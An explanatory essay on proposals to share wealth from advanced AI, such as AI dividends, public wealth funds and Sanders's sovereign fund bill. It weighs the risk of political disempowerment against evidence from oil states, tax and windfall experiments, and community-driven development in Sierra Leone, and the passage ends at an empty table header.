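# Sharing the Wealth from Advanced AI: Lessons from Community-Driven Development, Cash Transfers and Participatory Budgeting

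## What do proposals to share AI wealth offer, and what is at stake besides income?

Proposals to share AI wealth are plans to give the public part of what companies earn from artificial intelligence. Interest in them rests on a forecast that if AI systems come to do most of the work people now do for wages, income will flow mainly to whoever owns the systems, chips and robots, and few people own much of these. Most of the proposals offer money, often as an "AI dividend", a regular payment to the public from the profits, taxes or shares of AI companies. Some also give the public a role in decisions. If much of a country's income comes from AI, should people receive a payment, a say in how the companies and the country are run, or both?

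*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sets out the forecast in a simple model. Output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* (machines, including computer hardware and robots) and on cognitive work, which humans *H* and AI can both supply: *Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)). While AI still needs people to use it, human work keeps a sizeable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task alone, human work becomes optional and AI software multiplies quickly. The hardware it runs on becomes the scarce input, and that hardware's share of income climbs towards 100%.

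Ownership of capital is already very uneven. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Growiec and colleagues cite values of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They deliberately leave consumer preferences and market structure out of their model, and they give no date for full automation.

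### Personal choice and common decisions

Besides income, people could lose agency, which is a person's practical ability to choose and pursue their own aims. They could also lose collective decision power, which is a group's ability to decide common matters and have those decisions carried out, as when voters replace a government or a union wins a contract. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence those who govern or provide for them.

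A payment can raise people's agency while their collective decision power falls. A lorry driver whose firm switches to automated vehicles might receive a generous monthly payment that lets her leave a bad landlord, look after her father and train as a joiner. She would have more choice than she had in her job, but she would no longer belong to a union that the firm and the government had to take seriously because it could stop deliveries. If the government then cut the payment by a third, or the firm ran its vehicles down her street all night, she could complain and vote, but she and her old colleagues would have no work left to withhold. If that condition lasted, it would be disempowerment, even if she lived comfortably.

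Huang and Manning warn in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that citizens of a state that hands out benefits instead of collecting taxes become "passive recipients or clients, not stakeholders". Other scholars dispute this claim.

### A scale of control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to include robots that can do physical work.) Philanthropy ranks lowest. The owners of the machines give away some of the proceeds, and they can stop. Universal basic income (UBI), regular cash paid to everyone without conditions, ranks next. People on a UBI influence companies only indirectly, by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those companies.

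A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or dividends, gives the public somewhat more power. The state can act as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker, and it keeps collecting dividends if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital (UBC) goes further, since each person receives income-earning assets, such as shares, instead of payments, and can vote the shares directly. Trammell and Ho add the extreme case of citizens who own pieces of equipment fitted with a switch, which they could turn off much as strikers withdraw their labour.

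People who receive cash can buy shares if they want control, but Trammell and Ho give the usual reasons for providing something in kind instead. People may save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership may also protect people other than the owners, if concentrated capital would let a few wealthy people dominate politics. And a state can manage a large portfolio more cheaply than millions of small savers can. Trammell and Ho leave open how much weight these reasons deserve.

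### The proposals, from gifts to shares

The nearest thing to an AI dividend that people already receive is a small philanthropic programme. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) relayed news that two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, had begun paying $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The groups started with $300,000 and want AI companies to contribute more. BIEN added that the programme does not meet its definition of a basic income.

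Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits that equalled a substantial fraction of the world's output, such as 1%. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning describe the clause's sample schedule. A company would give 1% of each extra dollar of profit once its profits passed 0.1% of world output, and half of each extra dollar above 10%. Huang and Manning calculate that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. This seems to be a mistake, because the original schedule also has a 20% rate for profits between 1% and 10% of world output. With that rate included, the donation would be 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the company's profits.

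Their main objection still holds after the correction, because it concerns timing. The clause would apply only after one company had gained economic power with no modern precedent. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output, and the United States broke it up. Huang and Manning expect a company several times that size to be able to overturn, get round or ignore its pledge. They also think governments would probably split or nationalise such a company before the clause took effect, in which case it would do neither harm nor good.

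Their alternative is predistribution, which means spreading the resources that generate income before inequality grows. They want a future in which people already own capital, have skills and use AI tools to run small businesses, rather than one in which most people live on a UBI and hope that nobody reduces it. Their examples include AI literacy programmes and a fund that would give truck drivers shares in the autonomous trucking companies replacing them. They concede that a UBI could itself count as predistribution if it came early enough, but they doubt whether voters would support one before labour markets collapsed.

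*Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes the most modest of the payment plans. Its Digital Dividend would be a small universal cash benefit funded by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could enlarge it if joblessness became widespread and lasting. In the meantime, extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance would support workers displaced by AI.

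Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made his AI Dividend part of his campaign for Congress in April 2026. His campaign called it "an insurance policy" in a memo quoted by Axios in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores explains that payments would start only when economic triggers showed that AI was doing serious damage: a sustained fall in the share of people working or seeking work, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or rapid productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would come from a tax on commercial AI use, tax changes that made it cheaper to hire people than to replace them, and government warrants in the leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. Bores would set that price so high that the warrants paid off only if the companies succeeded spectacularly.

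Bores shares Huang and Manning's fear that the chance to act will close once a few companies hold the wealth. His warrants are meant to address this, because the government would acquire them early even though the payments might come late. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June, by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

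Public funds have attracted the most prominent backers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". President Trump has talked about the public becoming a partner in AI companies. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

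In August 2026 the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, would build it out of the existing UK Sovereign AI Fund and have it take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped to create private value. He offers this as his own suggestion, partly because of public mistrust. In a May poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 65% of the public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected a fair division.

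The most far-reaching proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares to the government until the government held 50% of the company. This tax, paid in shares, would apply proportionally to every class of stock, so the public would also hold half of the votes, even where founders have special voting stock. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business first. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), his office estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June's share prices and that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

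Sanders's proposal does not guarantee benefits, although his office describes them as guaranteed. It authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, but Congress would still have to vote to provide the money, and it could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

The bill is far from becoming law. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

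Nobody has a detailed bill for the largest proposals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has mentioned universal capital accounts as an alternative to a tax-financed UBI. Huang and Manning prefer UBC to UBI because assets can grow and give their owners a stake, but Growiec and colleagues' survey finds that both UBC and a UBI funded by capital taxes are the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Cash payments and shares can reduce inequality equally well, so the difference between them lies in who votes the shares.

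### Who would hold the votes

Sanders puts that question ahead of the money. In his speech previewing the bill, printed in the Congressional Record, the first of its two aims is to give Americans "a direct role in determining the future of this technology". He told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about the idea when they met. This is Sanders's account of a private conversation, though it fits the difference between a fund that pays people and one that can overrule the company.

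Trammell and Ho caution that control has several dimensions, and that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than UBC would, even though UBC ranks higher on their scale. Sanders's $7 trillion of shares, divided among roughly 340 million people, would come to about $20,000 each. A holding of that size is too small to affect a shareholder vote, and organising millions of such holders is slow and expensive. Some UBC schemes might also hand out shares with no votes at all. A single fund with half of the votes can block any measure that needs a majority of shareholders.

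Under the Sanders bill, citizens would control the fund only indirectly. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and name company directors. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent and with no more than four from one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The public would influence the commission through presidential and congressional elections, but no resident would vote directly on its decisions.

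Accountability requires that the people affected can find out what was done with money or power and can penalize misuse. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly, which meets the first requirement, but the means of penalizing misuse are weak.

A fund may also change the state's incentives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that public ownership may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that relies partly on their dividends has a reason to regulate them less strictly. The Sanders bill tries to address this by directing the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, but it also lists financial solvency, and the commissioners would have to decide which goal takes priority. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a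 Revived American Democracy*, are more hopeful and argue that critics of government stakes in companies overlook their "civic dividends". No country has yet run an AI fund of this kind, so there are no results to support either view.

### Three older ways of handing over money

There is a great deal of experience, though, with giving people money and some control over it.

In community-driven development (CDD), a government or donor gives a village or neighbourhood a lump sum, called a block grant, and lets the members choose projects and run them. Most programmes also pay for facilitation, which means outside help with meetings, inclusion rules and bookkeeping.

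A cash transfer goes straight to a person or household, who decide how to spend it. Some programmes attach conditions, such as keeping children in school, while others, including UBI, attach none.

In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The money stays in public hands, and officials carry out the winning projects.

Cash transfers let individuals decide how to use the money, while community-driven development and participatory budgeting leave the decision to a group, so together they bear on both agency and collective decision power. Their known problems include elite capture, in which local power-holders steer shared money towards themselves or their preferences; leakage, the share of programme money that nobody can account for; and clientelism, the trade of personal benefits for votes.

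Much of the best evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers might draw lots to decide which 100 of 200 villages receive a grant, then compare the two groups a few years later. Without the lottery, the grants might go to villages with energetic leaders, which would have done better anyway. Because the lottery means the groups initially differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the number of villages grows, researchers can attribute a large enough gap to the programme.

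Many of the outcomes, such as trust in officials, have no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviation (SD) units, which compare the change with how much the outcome varies between people. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points. A programme that raises the average by 0.2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the range past about 4 in every 100 people. A 1-point rise is 0.5 SD, a large effect that would move the same person past about 19 in every 100 people.

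## Why might people who live on transfers lose political power?

The lorry driver who can no longer strike has lost one way of putting pressure on her firm and her government. Some writers on AI go further and argue that if firms and governments stop needing most people's work, governments will gradually stop listening to the people they support, and the payments themselves will become insecure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a blunter one. Both compare this future with countries that live on oil today. Economists and political scientists have argued about those countries for decades, and a few have run experiments on how taxes and windfalls affect citizens.

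### What governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army, and it gets more of all this from an educated population that is willing to cooperate. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this dependence. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who sometimes refuse to obey.

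Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people out of self-interest, because people bring in money through taxes or profits, or can threaten the organisations' hold on power through elections or revolt. Silicon Valley companies, for example, gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because rivals would otherwise have hired them away.

AI could remove governments' financial reason to invest in their people. For more than a century, about 60% of American output has gone to labour. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would collect their revenue mainly from the companies that owned the systems, and a better school would no longer pay for itself in later income tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of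 its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If AI companies came to supply similarly large shares elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But the measure could mislead, because any large dividend funded by taxing AI companies would also move a country towards Saudi Arabia's level of dependence.

Automation could also protect rulers from their own people. A government that badly mistreats its soldiers' families today risks having the soldiers turn on it or stand aside. Kulveit and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to weaken that restraint, and AI surveillance to let a state detect and stop protests before they grow.

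They then apply this reasoning to redistribution. A government that taxes its citizens' work depends on their productivity and cooperation. If it distributes AI revenue instead, it no longer depends on either, and its citizens depend on it. Payments would therefore solve an economic problem by creating a political one, giving the state "economic leverage over humans".

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well on a universal income but lose influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to obtain necessities, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Drago and Laine think governments would have reasons to let relative disempowerment become absolute, since a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal income could fall behind countries that did not.

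*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart for risk managers, in which AI displaces people from paid work and they can no longer afford the basics. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to come afterwards, partly by making sure people's needs are met. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this remedy would deepen their dependence.

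The weakest step in the argument is from fewer reasons to look after people to no reasons at all. Drago and Laine list votes among the reasons, and a vote still counts when the voter stops earning. A government that needed nobody's taxes could still lose office for cutting a payment that most voters lived on. So the argument depends on a further claim, made by Kulveit and colleagues, that elections work only while voters also have economic power. They expect elections to continue, but with politicians relying on AI for advice and drafting, laws becoming too complicated for citizens to follow, and AI companies using their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. They concede that the influence people get from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it, and this also makes their claim hard to test directly.

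*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A slow decline ought to give voters time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that whoever objects first is at a competitive disadvantage, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge loses ground to those that do not. This reply is stronger for firms than for countries. A firm that falls behind its rivals can go bankrupt within a few years, whereas rich countries have kept very different tax rates and welfare systems for decades.

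### An argument about priorities

People who work on cash payments disagree about how much this risk matters. In October 2025 GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, and Asterisk Magazine held a panel discussion on sharing AI's wealth. Saffron Huang, who co-wrote the predistribution proposal and works on the social effects of AI at Anthropic, took the side against cash. She said a UBI might not last because a government that did not rely on people for revenue would have little reason to listen to them. She added that she was describing extreme automation, which might be decades away or might never come.

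Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, agreed with her. Piper thought that ordinary people have much of their power because everything would stop if they stopped working. After automation she could happily write stories for a hundred friends and run a homeschooling group, but nobody who controlled production or the use of force would need her to. She had also watched the American government dismantle USAID, its foreign aid agency, that spring, and she feared a system in which people survive on payments that someone else can end.

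Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, answered, "I just don't care that much about this problem." Some 800 million people live in extreme poverty, he said, and have to choose between eating more than once a day and buying medicine for a sick child. He found their problem far more tractable than one that office workers are forecast to face in twenty years. He accepted that the worry about democratic power was plausible, but disagreed with Piper about priorities.

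His colleague Caitlin Tulloch came closer to answering Piper. She said American foreign aid had shrunk but survived the collapse of USAID, because both parties support some of it and officials who follow the rules cannot end it quickly. Cuts take longer when more people have to agree to them. Foreign aid is also harder to protect than a national dividend would be, since its recipients cannot vote in American elections. But Tulloch expected the protection to be weaker if private owners or companies held the wealth, because fewer people would have to agree to a cut.

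### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest existing case to a state funded by AI, because they can fund themselves without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty or worse government than others. Wiens (2013) uses a model of bargaining between a state and its citizens to show that resource money can make a government less responsive by reducing its need to collect revenue from citizens.

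Devarajan (2018), in *How to Use Oil Revenues Efficiently*, argues that oil money escapes scrutiny because it goes to the government without passing through citizens' hands. Citizens may not know how much there is or think of it as theirs. As one result, he cites Chad, where building a classroom costs four times as much as in the next most expensive African country and 90% of non-wage health spending leaks away. He also cites Cameroon, which spends $50 per person on health but has the disease pattern of countries that spend $10.

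Devarajan also compares up to 138 countries. Among countries with similar average incomes, those whose oil income in 1995–2005 was larger by 10% of GDP had childhood immunisation coverage about 4 to 6 percentage points lower in the following decade. But when he adds a measure of citizens' political voice, countries with more voice have lower immunisation, the opposite of what his explanation predicts. He attributes this to the strong overlap between oil and weak voice, which makes their effects hard to separate. He also acknowledges that many of the African oil producers have been through wars. In the rich Gulf states, people spend many years in school and live long lives, though the teaching is poor.

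Outcomes differ widely even among dictatorships. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

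Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of most Gulf monarchies, Oman above all, to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because rulers who buy off a threat can return to repression once it has passed, and a state with advanced AI might detect every threat in advance. On this view, Omanis got clinics because their ruler had reason to fear them, and a future population living on AI dividends might give its rulers no such reason.

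Norway is the encouraging case. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, in Drago and Laine's 2025 figures. Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and an attentive press when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this harm. This is good news for today's democracies, although Drago and Laine stress that few countries are as well run as Norway.

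Some scholars doubt that oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that comparing oil states with other states confuses the effect of oil with other differences between them. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an absolute monarchy without oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, often starting before the country produced oil, and found that rising resource income did not generally make countries more authoritarian. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm does appear from the 1970s onwards. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, which went to governments once they nationalised their oil industries.

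If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger depends on who collects the money. AI profits now go to companies, as oil profits once did. A large public fund would move some of those profits to the state, as nationalisation did in oil-producing countries. It would then matter how much of the money the government could spend without anyone else's approval.

Windfalls inside a single country give a cleaner comparison, because places with and without them share the same laws and national politics. After a reform in 1999, some Indonesian districts received resource revenue while their neighbours across a provincial border did not. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* finds that the districts with the revenue spent more and did not lower local taxes, so the windfall did not break the tax link there. Brazilian towns receive larger federal transfers once their population passes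 set thresholds, so a town just above a threshold is much like one just below it except for the extra money. *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), by Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues, finds that this money led to more corruption and to less educated candidates for mayor. The money came from a higher level of government and not from oil, which suggests that unearned public money can harm government whatever its source.

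### When it pays to watch the government

Devarajan's remedy for oil states is to pay the oil money to citizens first and then tax some of it back. If the government pays you $1,000 and takes back $200, you have $800, the same as if it had paid you $800 and kept the rest. *Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies* (Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2011) uses a simple model to explain why paying the money out and taxing it back might still matter.

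In the model, the government has oil revenue *R*. It spends some on public goods, *g*, and diverts the rest, *s*, to itself. A citizen with income *Y* can spend part of it, *e*, on monitoring the government, and she consumes the rest, *c* = *Y* − *e*. Monitoring makes money harder to divert, so *g* rises with *e*. She increases *e* until she would lose as much from consuming one dollar less as she would gain from the extra public goods.

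She does not know *R*, and watching the government closely is worth her time only if it has a lot of money. She dislikes risk, so the less certain she is about *R*, the less she monitors.

Now suppose the government pays out a share *d* of the oil money and taxes the payments at a rate *t*. It has this much left to spend:

(1 − *d*)*R* + *tdR*

With *R* = 100, half of it paid out and a 20% tax on the payment, the government has 50 + 10 = 60. The citizen is now less uncertain about how much money the government has, for two reasons. The variance of the oil money that the government keeps falls from *V*(*R*) to (1 − *d*)²*V*(*R*), which is a quarter of the original when *d* is one half. She also knows how much tax the government has, because she paid it. With less uncertainty she monitors more, and the government diverts less.

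The tax matters less for informing people than Devarajan and colleagues suggest. Someone who receives a payment, and knows that the payments total half of the oil money, can calculate *R* without paying any tax. A dividend with a published formula could therefore inform people just as well.

In a second version, the citizen can pay for an audit that reveals *R* exactly. The audit costs less if she has paid more tax, and it costs more if the government is more secretive. As the tax rate rises, she monitors more at first and then less, because a heavy tax leaves her little money for monitoring. In simulations, her monitoring peaks at a tax rate of about 20%.

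Devarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data on 94 countries. Countries whose tax revenue was higher by 10% of GDP scored about half a point better on an index of voice and accountability that runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. They estimate that the benefit peaks when taxes reach 49% of GDP, but the curve is so slight that this peak could easily be due to chance. Causation may also run the other way, since people may pay taxes more willingly to a government that already listens to them.

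In Devarajan and Do's *Taxation, Accountability, and Cash Transfers*, citizens have more power over the government because they refuse to pay taxes unless they expect it to spend the money honestly. Devarajan sets out the possible outcomes in Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens*. If oil money covers everything the government wants, it doesn't need taxpayers and stays corrupt. It runs into trouble when the oil money falls short and it needs their taxes.

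In an invented example, a government has $100 million of oil revenue but needs $140 million. It asks for $40 million in tax and promises to spend it well. Citizens expect it to steal the money, so they refuse. Devarajan calls this the credibility trap. The government could instead give citizens $60 million of the oil money and ask for $100 million in tax. If it spends the money well, it still has $140 million. If it steals and citizens stop paying, it is left with $40 million, instead of the $100 million it would have had under the first plan. Because it now has more to lose by stealing, citizens can believe the promise, and they pay. A government that waits too long may no longer have enough oil money to hand over, and then the country stays poor.

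This escape depends on two conditions that AI might remove. First, the government must eventually run short of easy money, but Drago and Laine point out that AI, unlike oil, does not run out. Second, citizens must be able to refuse to pay tax, which they can't do if the state deducts it before sending out the dividend.

The plan may not work even for oil. Devarajan and colleagues advise against it where government is extremely weak or barely collects taxes. They prefer new producers such as Ghana, which had a reasonable tax system and no entrenched arrangements for its oil money. *Direct cash transfers to avoid the resource curse*, from the European development policy think tank ECDPM, argues that schemes that make sense to economists may not work in practice, because oil and minerals are not normal goods. Alaska has long paid its residents an oil dividend, and Devarajan and colleagues report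 that some people there want new personal taxes because the public has lost interest in how the state spends its money.

### Experiments with taxes and windfalls

Devarajan also suggests that people watch public money more closely when they think of it as theirs, a simpler idea that neither model includes. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) tested this in Blora, a district of Central Java that depends on resource revenue and central government transfers, in the months before its June 2010 election. The study involved 1,863 randomly chosen residents of 93 villages. One group, chosen at random, paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. A second experiment gave some people in each group facts about how the district spent its money and gave the rest unrelated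 information. People answered a survey and could also join a postcard campaign, which took a little effort and so was a stronger sign of interest than a survey answer.

The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and more likely to turn against the district head, but there was little sign that its members became more willing to take part in politics generally. They saw taxes as a larger part of the budget and felt that the budget belonged to them. Windfalls made people less curious about the budget, but when people in the windfall group learned how the government had spent the money, they cared about misuse as much as the tax group did.

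A team re-ran Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replication attempts. Re-running the code checks the calculations, but it can't show whether people would respond the same way to a real tax or for longer than the experiment lasted. Paler also measured what citizens did, not whether officials then behaved better.

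In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where few people had ever paid formal taxes. Collectors went door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Most households still did not pay, but residents of those neighbourhoods became more likely to attend the government's public meetings or submit evaluations of its work. Being asked for money by the state seems to have been enough to make some of them want a say in how it was run. The result is hard to apply to a dividend, where the state would give people money instead of asking for it.

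Other results weaken the case that people demand more accountability for tax money than for other public revenue. In *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equivalent Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (2019), Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues found that people demanded accountability to much the same degree whether public money was described to them as coming from oil, foreign aid or taxes. In later work, de la Cuesta and co-authors traced such demands to a sense of owning the money. Paler found that paying tax strengthened this sense, but the results from Ghana and Uganda suggest that people can also feel it about oil and aid.

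Together these experiments suggest that people can guard money they didn't earn if they regard it as theirs and can see where it goes. That supports describing an AI dividend as each citizen's share of a common asset, and reporting the fund's spending where people will see it without having to look for it. We can learn much less from the experiments about what happens when the government no longer needs the citizens who are watching it.

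### The case of pensioners

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work the market values little, especially the elderly, but also disabled and destitute people. These payments have lasted for generations, and Trammell and Ho see no reason they must end after automation.

Trammell and Ho use taxes as an example of a stable arrangement. If one rich person evades taxes, the others in effect act against him, because their taxes fund the courts that force him to pay. They keep paying partly because the same courts would pursue them if they stopped. If a few people owned a country's robots, taxes on them might support everybody else in the same way. But Trammell and Ho admit that this would depend on the owners continuing to enforce the arrangement on one another, and that a shock or a renegotiation could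 end it. They understand why people would want a firmer guarantee, and they do not say how likely a breakdown is.

Pensioners are a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument, in which people who stop producing soon stop receiving, but they have serious limits as evidence about a fully automated country. They paid taxes for decades and can say that they earned their pension. Workers support them partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. After full automation, there might be no working majority with those motives. On the other hand, people living on transfers would then be most of the electorate, which pensioners have never been, and a party would have to win an election before it could cut their payments.

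Whether people who live on transfers could win a political fight depends on whether elections still decide anything, and the history of oil offers some guidance. Countries that were already democratic when the oil money arrived mostly stayed democratic, while in the others, rulers treated people according to how much they feared them. That is a reason to settle who controls an AI fund early, while workers such as lorry drivers can still stop deliveries.

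## How does community-driven development work, and does it deliver?

In community-driven development (CDD) programmes, aid donors put shared funds under the control of ordinary people. Donors have done this in tens of thousands of villages, and researchers have compared some of them with similar villages that got nothing. The grants are small, averaging about $5 per person a year, though a typical grant in Indonesia was enough to double local government spending.

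*Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018) reviews the randomised trials of these programmes and finds that villages can build useful things with the money, but that running a project rarely changes how they make other decisions. Casey helped run the trial with the best results, in Sierra Leone.

### One village's grant

The Sierra Leonean programme, GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio), began work in January 2006 with World Bank support, four years after the civil war ended. *The GoBifo Project Evaluation Report* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2011) describes how it operated.

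GoBifo assigned each facilitator six villages, which averaged about 50 households and 300 people. The facilitator lived in one and spent about a day a week in each of the others. In each village, the facilitator first helped residents choose a village development committee, or retrained the existing committee in the roughly half of villages that had one. Committee members learned budgeting, bookkeeping and how to buy materials. The village then opened a bank account, which few villages already had, and chose three people to sign for withdrawals, at least one of whom had to be a woman.

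Planning took several months. Before the programme, 59% of men who attended a village meeting spoke at it, compared with 29% of women. The facilitator therefore split residents into women, adult men and "youths" (aged 18 to 35), and each group drew up its own plan before the whole village combined them. Residents started with a ten-year vision, cut it down to a three-year plan and ended with a one-year list of uses for the grant. They sent the list to a ward committee chaired by their elected councillor, which passed it to the district council for approval.

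Wards had approved the plans by early 2007, but the first money didn't arrive until late that year because GoBifo had trouble hiring financial staff and finishing its manual. The village received 14 million leones, about $4,700, in three instalments. Before releasing the second and third, the facilitator checked the accounts and the progress of the work. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel explain in *Reshaping Institutions* that villages also had to show that women and young people were taking part. Across all the villages, 43% of projects were local public works such as latrines, community centres and school repairs. Another 26% were in farming, 17% in job training and small businesses, and 14% in livestock or fishing.

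This support was expensive. Casey calculates that GoBifo spent 63 cents on facilitation for each dollar of grants. With management and monitoring included, the total was about a dollar.

Most households took part, but more as labourers than as planners. When Casey and colleagues surveyed randomly chosen residents, 83% said their household had contributed something, usually unskilled labour, and 90% had benefited from at least one project. Only 41% had attended a meeting to draft the plan. When asked who had made the main choices, 43% said "everyone" and 38% said only the chief and other "big ones". Only 18% thought they knew how large the grant was, and just 23 of those people gave the right figure. In Paler's Indonesian experiment, people watched over windfalls once they knew how the government had spent them. Most GoBifo villagers would have struggled to do the same because they didn't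 know the size of the grant.

### Why let villages decide?

One reason to decide locally, given by the economist Wallace Oates, is that local people know more than a distant ministry about what they need and what they have. Where needs differ from place to place, the best level for a decision is the smallest one that includes everyone affected and still gets the savings from working at scale. A village is the right level for a well that only its residents use, but not for a trunk road, because the villagers would ignore everyone who drives through.

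Villages seem to want different things. The most popular type of project usually receives only about a third of a programme's money, and in the Philippines five types of project were each the first choice of at least a tenth of residents.

Amartya Sen and Elinor Ostrom inspired a more ambitious argument. Sen, an economist and philosopher, measured development by people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be, so a say in decisions has value in itself. Ostrom, a political scientist who co-wrote the World Bank's guide to CDD, studied how communities manage common resources through trust and rules they make themselves. Designers of CDD programmes hoped that people who had run one project together would find it easier to run the next.

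Casey and colleagues' model separates the two arguments by distinguishing the cost of materials from the difficulty of organising people. A village that wants a latrine must deal with both. The grant makes materials cheaper, but only while it lasts. The committee, the bank account and the experience of working together might make organising permanently easier. If only Oates is right, GoBifo villages should end up with more latrines. If Sen and Ostrom's followers are right too, those villages should also find it easier to start something new after the facilitator has left.

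The quotas and meetings can be defended even on Oates's terms. The economist Pranab Bardhan warned that local bosses may end up with the money sent to a village if nobody holds them to account. Requiring women to sign for withdrawals could protect the latrine fund as well as empower the women.

### How the designs differ

Programmes elsewhere follow the same outline but vary the money and the rules.

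| Programme | Grant | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
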